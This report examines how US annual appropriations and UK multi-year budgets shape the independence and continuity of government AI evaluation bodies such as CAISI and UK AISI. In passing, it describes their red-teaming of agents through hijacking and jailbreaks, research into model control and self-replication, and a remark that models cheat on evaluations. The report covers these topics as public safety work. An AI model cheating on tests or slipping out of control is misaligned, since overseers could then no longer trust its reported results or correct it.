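# How funding models for government AI evaluation bodies affect their independence and continuity

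## What government AI evaluation bodies do, and what independence and continuity mean

A government AI evaluation body is a public institution that tests advanced AI models and reports on what they can do and how safe they are. The British and American governments created the first two, each called an AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the month the United Kingdom hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Australia have since founded their own, and the European Commission does related work through its AI Office. The AI Office can fine companies that break EU law. Most of the others cannot approve or block models or punish anybody, so their influence depends on whether companies, ministers and the public trust their findings, and on whether they keep producing them. The source of a body's funding can affect both its credibility and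 its ability to continue.

The American body (the US center) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three companies it now tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

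### Testing and reporting

Evaluations start by asking whether a model could cause harm, such as by helping somebody break into a computer network or design a dangerous molecule. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a recruitment page, describes how the US center divides this work. Its cyber team measures how well a model finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them and automates the steps of an attack. Some of these tests run automatically, and people assist in others. The chemistry and biology team examines how well models predict and design biological molecules, and builds benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) to track their progress. An agent security team attacks AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools. For example, it tries to hijack an agent or to "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Another team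 compares American and foreign models and estimates how their abilities will develop.

UK AISI does much of the same work and also studies how models themselves behave. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists research on whether a model behaves as its developer intended, whether people could keep control of one that did not, and whether a model could copy itself or do AI research without human help. The institute also studies how AI might influence people's views.

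Both bodies test models before and after release. Early testing lets developers fix weaknesses before the model is public. Testers can also assess released models that no company offered them in advance. For example, the US center assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. In an October 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a British minister told Parliament that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models since its founding.

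The results go to developers, governments and, in part, the public. Developers get the details they need to fix problems. UK AISI's experts look for ways around the safeguards of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both to inform governments about the risks and to help companies strengthen their systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Ministers get briefings and occasional warnings. In November 2026, UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that the government published. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*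 (2026).

The public sees less of the AI Security Institute's work. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, wrote soon after the institute's founding that the institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent gaming of the tests, and would publish only selected results. It would not label any system "safe" or "unsafe", and developers would still decide whether to release their models. Some public reports are still quite specific. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the institute published the conclusion that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

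### The US center's three names

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, under a 2023 executive order from President Biden. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* justified the change by criticizing "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. It also directed the center to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign models, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

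The center got its third name after Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their vocabulary (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By the end of that month, NIST had begun to call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or "CAISSI". The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

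The 2025 change went further, giving the center a new brief and dropping the word "safety" from its name. Even so, testing changed less than many people expected. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recalled predictions that the center would turn from safety to speeding up AI, and noted that it had kept evaluating models. A name is therefore a poor guide to the staff's work, but it helps date a document, since "CAISI" points to the period between June 2025 and September 2026.

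### Access is mostly voluntary

In both countries, companies decide whether to give the evaluation body a model to test before release. The US center signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, which have since been renegotiated, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A month later, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under its terms, nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory license or permit.

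According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, no company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on the center's findings, and no statute sets out the center's responsibilities.

Britain also relies on voluntary agreements. The government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Canadian developer Cohere include commitments to work with UK AISI. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but Britain had announced no compulsory testing by August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

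AI developers give UK AISI access to their models voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute, though it had given access to similar organizations in the United States, the Financial Times reported. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

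UK AISI runs on public money, but the episode shows that a company it tests could still take away something it needed. It would be wrong to read a motive into this, such as punishment for something the institute had published. Still, this dependence gives an evaluation body a reason to keep developers willing to cooperate, which might lead it to soften a sentence in a report or agree to delay publication. Developers also need the institute. Transformer observed that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish alongside new models list weaknesses found by UK AISI, and a company presumably gains some credibility from this. It is hard to tell from outside how strong the pressure on the institute is in practice, but public funding alone clearly does not guarantee independence from industry.

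### What independence means

techUK called UK AISI "an independent evaluator" when the institute was part of a government department and answered to a minister. The description made sense if it meant independent of the companies, but very little if it meant independent of the government. A claim that a body is independent therefore needs to specify whom it is independent from, over what, and which uses of money it is protected against.

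Three parties have an interest in what an evaluation body concludes. Companies want to release their products and look responsible. The executive (the president or prime minister and their departments) may want to promote a national industry, avoid embarrassment or keep a finding secret. The legislature approves the funding and asks questions. Its interest is the easiest to mistake for interference, because a body that spends public money ought to answer to elected representatives. When the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that UK AISI had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, it was asking for accountability. A committee that cut the institute's budget because it disliked a result would be interfering.

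People can also influence the same body without any improper instruction. This is usually called capture, which means that a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees, through money, careers, a shared outlook or dependence on their cooperation. Careers matter because most of the expertise is in the companies. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and in 2026 also advised the prime minister on AI, and so had ties to both a tested company and the head of the executive. These ties are not evidence of bias, and an institute that refused to hire from industry would probably test badly. But a body's accounts do not show every tie that could influence it.

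What a body is free to decide matters as much as who is pressing on it. There are at least four decisions to protect:

- Choice of tests: which models and dangers to examine, and how hard to look.
- Findings: what the staff conclude from the results.
- Publication: who gets to read the conclusions, in how much detail and when.
- Staff: whom the body hires, promotes and dismisses, including its director.

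A body can keep one of these freedoms and lose another. Staff may reach an honest finding that nobody outside government reads, which was the worry behind Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) on a reported order to CAISI to stop publishing. Freedom over findings is worth less if someone else picks the tests, since an evaluator can report truthfully on tests that were never likely to produce bad news. Because outsiders see only selected results, they often cannot tell whether a favorable report reflects how the model performed or has been softened.

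Funding could distort these decisions in several ways. The crudest is the threat of cuts, since a funder who can reduce or end payments can penalize an unwelcome finding. A funder with no say over the amount has much less influence. Conditions attached to the money, such as a list of tasks or a deadline, can also distort decisions. Even a reasonable deadline can lead an agency to put finishing reviews ahead of doing them carefully. A body that cannot afford its own experts and computers will rely on those of AI companies, even if it is legally independent. This is part of why UK AISI's priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources matters.

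### What continuity means

Continuity is the ability to keep doing the work. It can fail within days, over several years, or when a new government arrives.

The shortest interruption is a funding lapse, or shutdown, which happens in the United States when an appropriation expires without a replacement. Even a few weeks' closure can matter because these bodies work to the companies' schedules. The access period in Trump's June 2026 order lasts at most 30 days, so a body that closed for a month could miss all of it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and its successor, GLM-5.3, on August 14, so a report on GLM-5.2 would have lost much of its value if it had arrived after GLM-5.3 came out.

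Budgets that rise and fall from year to year threaten continuity. Testing depends on people who know how the last set of tests went wrong, and some of that knowledge never gets written down. Models also cheat on evaluations, a problem both bodies have written about, so last year's tests cannot simply be rerun unattended. UK AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). AI companies want the same people, so an institute that cannot promise a salary beyond next autumn will struggle to hire them, and it can lose them even in a year when its funding arrives.

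A change of government can interrupt an evaluation body's work even if its budget does not change. New ministers may alter the mandate, replace the director or move the body to another department. A new administration gave the US center its 2025 mandate. UK AISI changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, under a government elected the year before. When Burnham took office, the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announced the institute's move from the science department to the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned in July 2026 that moving responsibilities between departments brings uncertainty and a loss of focus. It was referring to the science department as a whole, but a small institute has fewer people to spare for a reorganization.

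An evaluation body has continuity if competent people are still examining new models and reporting on them. Its formal survival is a weak test of this, because an office may keep its name and website while its best staff leave, or change its name twice while the same team goes on testing.

### Four ways to pay, and one permission

Under annual appropriations, a legislature passes a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually within one fiscal year (October to September in the United States). The agency then needs a new appropriation for the next year.

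A multi-year budget sets out funding for several years, so a body can hire people and buy equipment based on it. A later government can still revise the plan.

A user fee is a charge that a company pays an agency for a service it requests, such as the review of a new drug. The agency's income then depends partly on how many companies request its services and on the terms it has agreed with them.

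A levy, or assessment, is a compulsory charge on all firms of a given kind to cover a public body's costs. A firm owes it even if it has asked the body for nothing or refuses to cooperate.

Excepted status is a legal permission to work during a funding lapse, when most activities that relied on the expired appropriation must stop. It provides no money, so excepted employees are paid only after funding returns. Exempt activities don't need this permission because their funding has not lapsed. Unspent fees that an agency collected in earlier years can make some of its work exempt.

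## Annual appropriations: how the US center gets its money

The US center has no budget line of its own in American law. Each year Congress appropriates money for NIST's research, and NIST and the Commerce Department give the center a share, within limits that congressional appropriators set. Different people make these decisions over more than a year. Fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) shows how the decisions fit together.

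### Fiscal 2026, from request to allocation

The annual cycle begins in the executive branch, where NIST proposes a budget to the Commerce Department. The department sends its own version to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and the president then sends a request to Congress. The process is slow enough that in June 2026 NIST's budget office was already planning for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). For fiscal 2026, the president requested $831.9 million for NIST, 28 percent less than the previous year's $1,156.9 million.

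Congress can ignore the request, and in this case it did. The appropriations committee of each chamber writes its own bill. The Senate committee reported a bill with $1.605 billion for NIST on July 17, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The House committee approved $1.28 billion in September by 34 votes to 28, according to Friedman's (2025) *House appropriators advance fiscal 2026 Commerce Dept. budget bill*. Neither bill had become law when the fiscal year began on October 1, and a record-long shutdown followed. Negotiators published a compromise on January 5, 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed it on January 23, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, when almost a third of the fiscal year had passed.

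The law gave NIST $1.847 billion, 60 percent more than in 2025, but $663.2 million of that was for earmarks for projects outside NIST that individual members of Congress requested. The budget for NIST's own laboratory research, which pays for the center, fell by $13.25 million to $843.9 million, according to the March 2026 slides by Gates and Szakal.

The joint explanatory statement that accompanies an appropriations law matters more to the center than the law's own text. Negotiators from both chambers attach this statement to a compromise bill to break down its totals. In the 2026 statement, they set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the center. The bills tend to be much vaguer. For example, the paragraph on NIST's research account in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science,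 and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) provides $1 billion for "necessary expenses" and mentions neither AI nor the center.

For 2026, Congress directed agencies to follow the statement as well as the act. It also required each agency to submit a spending plan within 45 days, and barred agencies from cutting any program listed in the statement, or moving money away from it, without the committees' approval. NIST's plan was therefore due around March 9. On March 27, with almost half the fiscal year over, Gates and Szakal listed it as "under Executive Branch review".

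In the last step, NIST's leadership allocates the center a budget from the research account, which also funds the AI work of NIST's other laboratories. The center has no separate account, so it gets no money directly from the Treasury. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million and 93 posts for the whole AI line in 2026, including the center.

### What "up to" permits

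"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST would have violated that instruction if it had spent $54 million on AI in 2026. "Up to $10,000,000" sets only a maximum for the center, so read literally, it allows NIST to spend $3 million on the center, or nothing. The minimum protects AI research at NIST in general, and a director could meet it with work that has little to do with testing frontier models (the most capable ones).

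There is no sign that NIST used this freedom against the center in 2026. The agency's budget office put the center's base at $11 million, slightly above the ceiling. The wording would matter more under a director or commerce secretary who wanted a smaller center. The rule against cutting listed programs might then protect it, though it isn't clear that a sum with no minimum can be "cut" under that rule.

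A ceiling also makes it harder to give the center more money. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 70 percent of NIST's research account is flexible, and proposes that NIST shift some of it to the center. NIST could do this in principle, but it would exceed a figure the appropriators specified, in a year when they had told agencies to ask before moving money.

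### Stopgaps and a growing body

When Congress has not finished its appropriations bills, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies funded at about last year's rate until a set date. This is mostly a nuisance for an agency whose work changes little, but a new body with a growing list of tasks has to take on the added work with about the same funding.

Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution that dropped earmarks but continued most other funding, so NIST's laboratory research received $857.2 million, the same as in 2024. The center's funding was also flat, at $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, Lutnick gave the center a new brief and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added to its work. Flat funding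 also buys less each year, and NIST calculated that it would need $947,000 more in 2027 to continue its existing AI work.

Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap funding resolution. The 2025 resolution, for example, raised funding for two Justice Department accounts. But someone has to request an exception and get Congress to agree, and a $10 million office inside a billion-dollar account is easy to overlook.

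The same thing is happening in fiscal 2027. The current stopgap runs from October 1 to December 11, 2026. If the money is spread evenly over the year, a $10 million budget provides about $2 million for those ten weeks, while the $27 million that the administration requested for the center would have provided more than $5 million. Even if Congress agrees to the larger sum later, the center will have fewer months left to hire people with it.

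Most appropriations for running an agency expire at the end of the year, but NIST can carry over its research money. The House bill for 2027 makes that money available "until expended", and NIST carried $81.0 million of unspent research money from 2025 into 2026. So the center is probably not under pressure to spend its budget before September 30. Its problem is that its managers can't know how much money it will get next year.

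That uncertainty affects hiring first. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. A manager who has $10 million and expects $27 million next year must decide whether to make offers before the money exists. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted the center to attract people for "tours of duty". Short tours suit an uncertain budget, but they also mean that the center keeps losing people who understand the previous year's tests.

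Cloud companies offer better prices to customers who commit for several years, but a federal agency generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided. The center can buy computing in smaller amounts, or borrow it from other agencies or the companies it tests, though borrowing from those companies makes it somewhat less independent.

### A loan to fill the gap

In fiscal 2025 and 2026 the center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. The Institute for Progress counts $5 million of the loan in each year and so estimates the center's 2026 operating budget at about $15 million. Transformer used the same figure.

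The loan was for developing best practices for managing AI risks and evaluating models so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than the center's current brief. It is also hard to trace in NIST's accounts. The budget submission shows a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million "for IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which hosts the fund. This looks like the first part of the loan, though NIST does not name the fund there, and no matching transfer appears for 2026.

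A loan also raises the question of who repays it. In June 2026 Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, offered an amendment on "reimbursement of loans" to a bill about the center and then withdrew it, according to the committee's record of the session.

Now that the two years are over, the center may be worse off than the flat $10 million suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives its allocation as $10 million a year. The stopgap funds the center at last year's appropriation, which does not include the loan. Unless some of the loan is left over, the center has lost about a third of its working budget without anyone in Congress voting to cut it.

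The Institute for Progress lists other ways the executive branch could support the center. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses, and other agencies could pay the center for evaluations or lend it staff. Each would help for a while, but each depends on the goodwill of officials whom the center's findings might embarrass. Such support therefore leaves the center more exposed to the executive branch than an appropriation does.

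### What the tasks would cost

The Institute for Progress also made the most detailed public estimate of the funding the center needs. Its staff sorted the tasks in Lutnick's 2025 announcement and the AI Action Plan into four groups and estimated the cost of the people each would require. They spoke to members of leading evaluation organizations and compared their numbers with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. Developing tests and standards would cost the most, at $24.6 million a year. Monitoring AI and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, sharing results and working with industry and foreign standards bodies $10.2 million, and bringing AI experts into government $3.5 million. Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing would raise the total from $52 million to $84 million.

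Pay accounts for most of the estimate. The $350,000 per person is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. The institute used the same rate for everybody, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. It then added 10 percent of staff and overhead costs for contracts and 8 percent for computing. The computing figure, only about $6 million a year, is probably the weakest in the estimate, because testing costs more as models take on longer tasks.

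The same exercise produced a cheaper option, a "limited" center costing $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but would have little time for industry or international partners.

The estimate deserves some caution. The institute writes in its summary that the center needs "at least" $84 million, but uses "up to" in the heading over its calculation. It is also campaigning for more funding, and in April 2026 it joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and two dozen other organizations in asking House appropriators to exceed the 2026 amounts. But it published its spreadsheet, so readers who doubt the total can change the assumptions. The AI Action Plan recommends these tasks but does not order them, so the government could also close part of the gap by asking the center to do less.

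### Two bills, and why an authorization guarantees nothing

Members of Congress have proposed larger sums. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By July, in Transformer's view, this provision had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

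Obernolte's narrower AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered but then withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer traced the figure to a House rule that keeps bills from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte also conceded that nobody yet knew the right number.

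Even a $100 million authorization would not itself have provided any money. An authorization creates a program or sets a ceiling on its spending. Appropriators, who sit on a different committee, then decide each year how much money to provide. Congress could authorize $100 million in one law and appropriate $10 million in the next without contradicting itself.

Congress can also fund a program that has no current authorization. The center has received money every year since fiscal 2024 without any authorization of its own, and in the 2026 agreement Congress told NASA to keep making research awards to small businesses even though the authorization for that program had lapsed. Apart from its dollar figure, the AI Security and Innovation Act would still help the center by setting out its duties in statute. A commerce secretary rewrote the center's mandate in 2025 with a press statement, and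 could not change statutory duties so easily.

### Fiscal 2027 in early December 2026

The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would expand the center. It would raise NIST's AI budget from $56 million to $73 million and add 34 posts. Almost all of the increase is for the center. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's background paper for Kratsios's July hearing, puts the center's budget under the request at $27 million, while NIST's slides put it at $28 million. About $11 million of the new money would pay for testing American and foreign systems, and $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models.

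This is close to the institute's "limited" center, but the institute pointed out that officials prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. Both were much better than their predecessors at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. A budget prepared more than a year ahead will often be one or two model generations behind.

The same request would expand the center while cutting NIST as a whole by more than half. Much of that cut comes from removing earmarks, but NIST's laboratories would also shrink, with biotechnology measurement losing $20.4 million and basic measurement science $52.9 million.

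| Fiscal year | NIST total | NIST laboratory research | The center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,460.0M | $857.2M | $10M |
| 2025 (continuing resolution) | $1,156.9M | $857.2M | $10M, plus part of the loan |
| 2026 | $1,847.1M | $843.9M | up to $10M, plus the rest of the loan |
| 2027, president's request | $853.9M | $729.2M | $27M |
| 2027, House committee bill | $1,299.8M | $725.4M | no figure in the bill's NIST section |

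The bill that the House committee reported in May would reverse a little under half of the proposed cut to NIST's total budget by restoring a program for small manufacturers and adding earmarks. But laboratory research funding would fall $119 million below its 2026 level, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, leaving it slightly below the president's request.

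The Senate committee released its version only in November. The text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) is dated November 12 and marked as a draft for markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill. The Senate figures for most civilian research stay close to those of 2026, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published on November 19 by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group.

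As of December 5, 2026, the two chambers had not reconciled their bills, and the stopgap had six days left. The stopgap also extended the Technology Modernization Fund (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), but the center has no known new loan from the fund. If Congress passes another stopgap, the center will probably stay at about $10 million. If it passes nothing, funding will lapse. Only a full-year bill is likely to raise the center's budget, and the amount will depend on a phrase in an explanatory statement that is still unfinished.

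### The case for paying this way

There are still good reasons to fund a tester of AI models through appropriations. The first is that the center does not depend on the companies it tests for its budget. It receives its $10 million whether or not its last report embarrassed OpenAI, and it loses no money when a company withholds a model from testing.

Some companies want the center to have more money. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more funding and support, and the software company Workday and a software trade association signed the April letter to House appropriators. Because Congress provides the money, companies have to persuade elected members and cannot attach conditions to a payment of their own. Lobbying still gives them influence, which they could also use to seek a smaller center. But appropriators also hear from many other people,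 and their decision covers a whole year's work rather than one test.

Appropriations also leave a public record. Anyone can look up what the president asked for, how members voted and what they told NIST to do. A citizen who thinks $10 million is too little, or a waste, knows which representatives to complain to. The record is weakest on how the money is finally spent, because the explanatory statement gives only a ceiling and the executive branch reviews the spending plan internally.

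Lastly, a legislature that pays for a body can correct it. At the June markup, members of the House Science Committee added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that do AI research, without needing the agreement of the center's director or the companies. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its assessments. Appropriators can also protect a body from the executive. In 2026 they rejected a $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee.

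This protection is slow and depends on the executive spending what Congress provides. The Stand Up for Science Foundation described growing concern in Congress about science agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend money. Senators responded with stricter reporting rules in their 2027 bills. Appropriators can use those rules to find out that a department has spent less than they wanted, but if the instruction was "up to $10,000,000", the department will still have followed it.

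## Multi-year government budgets: the United Kingdom, the European Union and others

On October 30, 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published budget plans that ran to March 2030. DSIT (2025) put UK AISI's budget at £66 million for the financial year ending March 2026 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years, £240 million in all. The US government was then a month into a shutdown, and the US center had no reliable budget figure for even one year ahead.

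### How a British settlement works

In a UK spending review, the Treasury negotiates several years of spending limits with the other departments. The June 2025 review set limits on day-to-day spending up to 2028–29 and on capital spending up to 2029–30. The Treasury counts research and development as capital, so UK AISI's figures cover the longer period. Each department then divides its total among the bodies it funds. The £240 million for UK AISI came out of £2 billion that the science department received for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

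The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a British advocacy group, noted in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) that DSIT's multi-year plan was the first since 2022, and welcomed the greater security it offered.

Parliament still votes on the money every year. Departments submit requests called Estimates, and an act of Parliament authorizes the spending. In law, then, UK AISI depends on annual approval almost as much as the US center does. But British ministers write the Estimates and normally command a majority in the House of Commons, and a government that lost a vote on them would be expected to resign or call an election. Parliament also approves an advance to cover the first months of each year. Britain has no separately elected president who can deadlock with the legislature over the budget, so it does not have American-style funding lapses.

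Ministers can also use the Estimates to revise their plans during the year. In 2025–26, for example, DSIT reported £40.5 million in funding added to a government AI program since the spending review, and moved £14.5 million for life sciences manufacturing between years.

### From start-up money to a flat budget

UK AISI began in April 2023 as a taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. When Sunak's Conservative government turned it into an institute that November, it promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The Labour government elected in 2024 was not bound by that promise, but it funded the institute for the same period in its own review. In November 2026 Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with founding "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI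 debate with Andy Burnham*). Support from both main parties has probably done as much for the institute's continuity as the form of its budget.

The 2025 plan gave the institute secure funding, but it cut the budget by 9 percent in the first year and then froze it. DSIT said the amount would "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about as much as £56.5 million did in 2026–27. Over the same four years, the department's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. The US center's flat $10 million causes the same problem on a smaller scale, although UK AISI's managers at least knew about it in advance.

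Ministers changed the plan after a year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This equals half of the four-year settlement, but the announcement didn't say what period it covers. If the Treasury spreads it evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year.

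Its workload is growing too. At the end of November, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. The institute must also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Ministers can keep adding to a body's work after a settlement has fixed its funding.

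In principle, a longer budget should help most with hiring. The institute's roughly 100 technical experts can expect their jobs to outlast the current year, and its priority access to public computers lets them plan large experiments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited the institute with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than private companies. It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from a secure budget rather than the appeal of the work. The budget also cannot guarantee that particular people stay. Jade Leung, who helped build the institute, gave up her full-time government roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became its vice-chair.

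The October package also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The Treasury will contribute £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Because the lab's main task isn't to judge those companies' products, the credits create less of a conflict of interest than they would at UK AISI, where the same amount would be close to the original four-year budget.

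### Two comparisons with the US center

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets seem to conflict. ABC News put the US center's allocation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

Both ratios fit the British government's figures. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million announced in October to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the possible comparisons are:

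| UK AISI's budget | Compared with the $10M US appropriation | Compared with $15M, including half the US loan |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26: £66M (about $89M) | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| 2026–27: £60M (about $80M) | 8.1 times | 5.4 times |

The one-eighth figure matches a comparison of the center's appropriation alone with the current British budget. Transformer also counted half the loan, and its "almost six times" best fits the previous year's British budget. Neither outlet published its full calculation, so the budget years are inferred.

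The gap is probably widening. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, and a British budget of £100 million would be about 13 times the center's $10 million. Even if Congress provided the $27 million the administration requested, UK AISI would have about five times as much.

### What the settlement does not protect

The settlement spares UK AISI from bargaining over its survival every year, but the figures in it are plans that ministers can change. DSIT called them "a guide" and reserved the right to move money from programs that underspend or do not deliver the expected results. Ministers could use this flexibility to help the institute or to shrink it.

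Ministers can also change the institute's purpose without changing its budget. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, gave the AI Security Institute its present name. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The change needed no vote because the institute was a directorate of his department.

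Burnham's government abolished that department in 2026, less than a year after it published its budget plan to 2030, and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked for assurance that UK AISI could keep up its momentum. He expected the reorganization to take 12 months, about three generations of frontier models. The minister Ruth Anderson confirmed that the £9.22 billion budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, would continue, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. UK AISI's extra money in October suggests that the move did not put its funding at risk.

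Funding is also certain for a shorter period than the table of figures covers. The government that ran the 2025 review committed to a new one every two years, so the next would be due in 2027. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, a few months into the last year of the plan.

A founding statute would offer firmer protection, since ministers would need Parliament's consent to abolish the institute. The government once promised to put what was then the AI Safety Institute "on a statutory footing", according to Radmore's summary in *Government responds on governance of AI*. But when an MP asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

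In 2026 the debate has led to recommendations but no bill for the institute. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models as one of ten gaps in British AI policy. On November 30 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill covers the security of data centers and of essential services such as hospitals and energy companies. The announcement included no legislation on UK AISI's status or its access to models.

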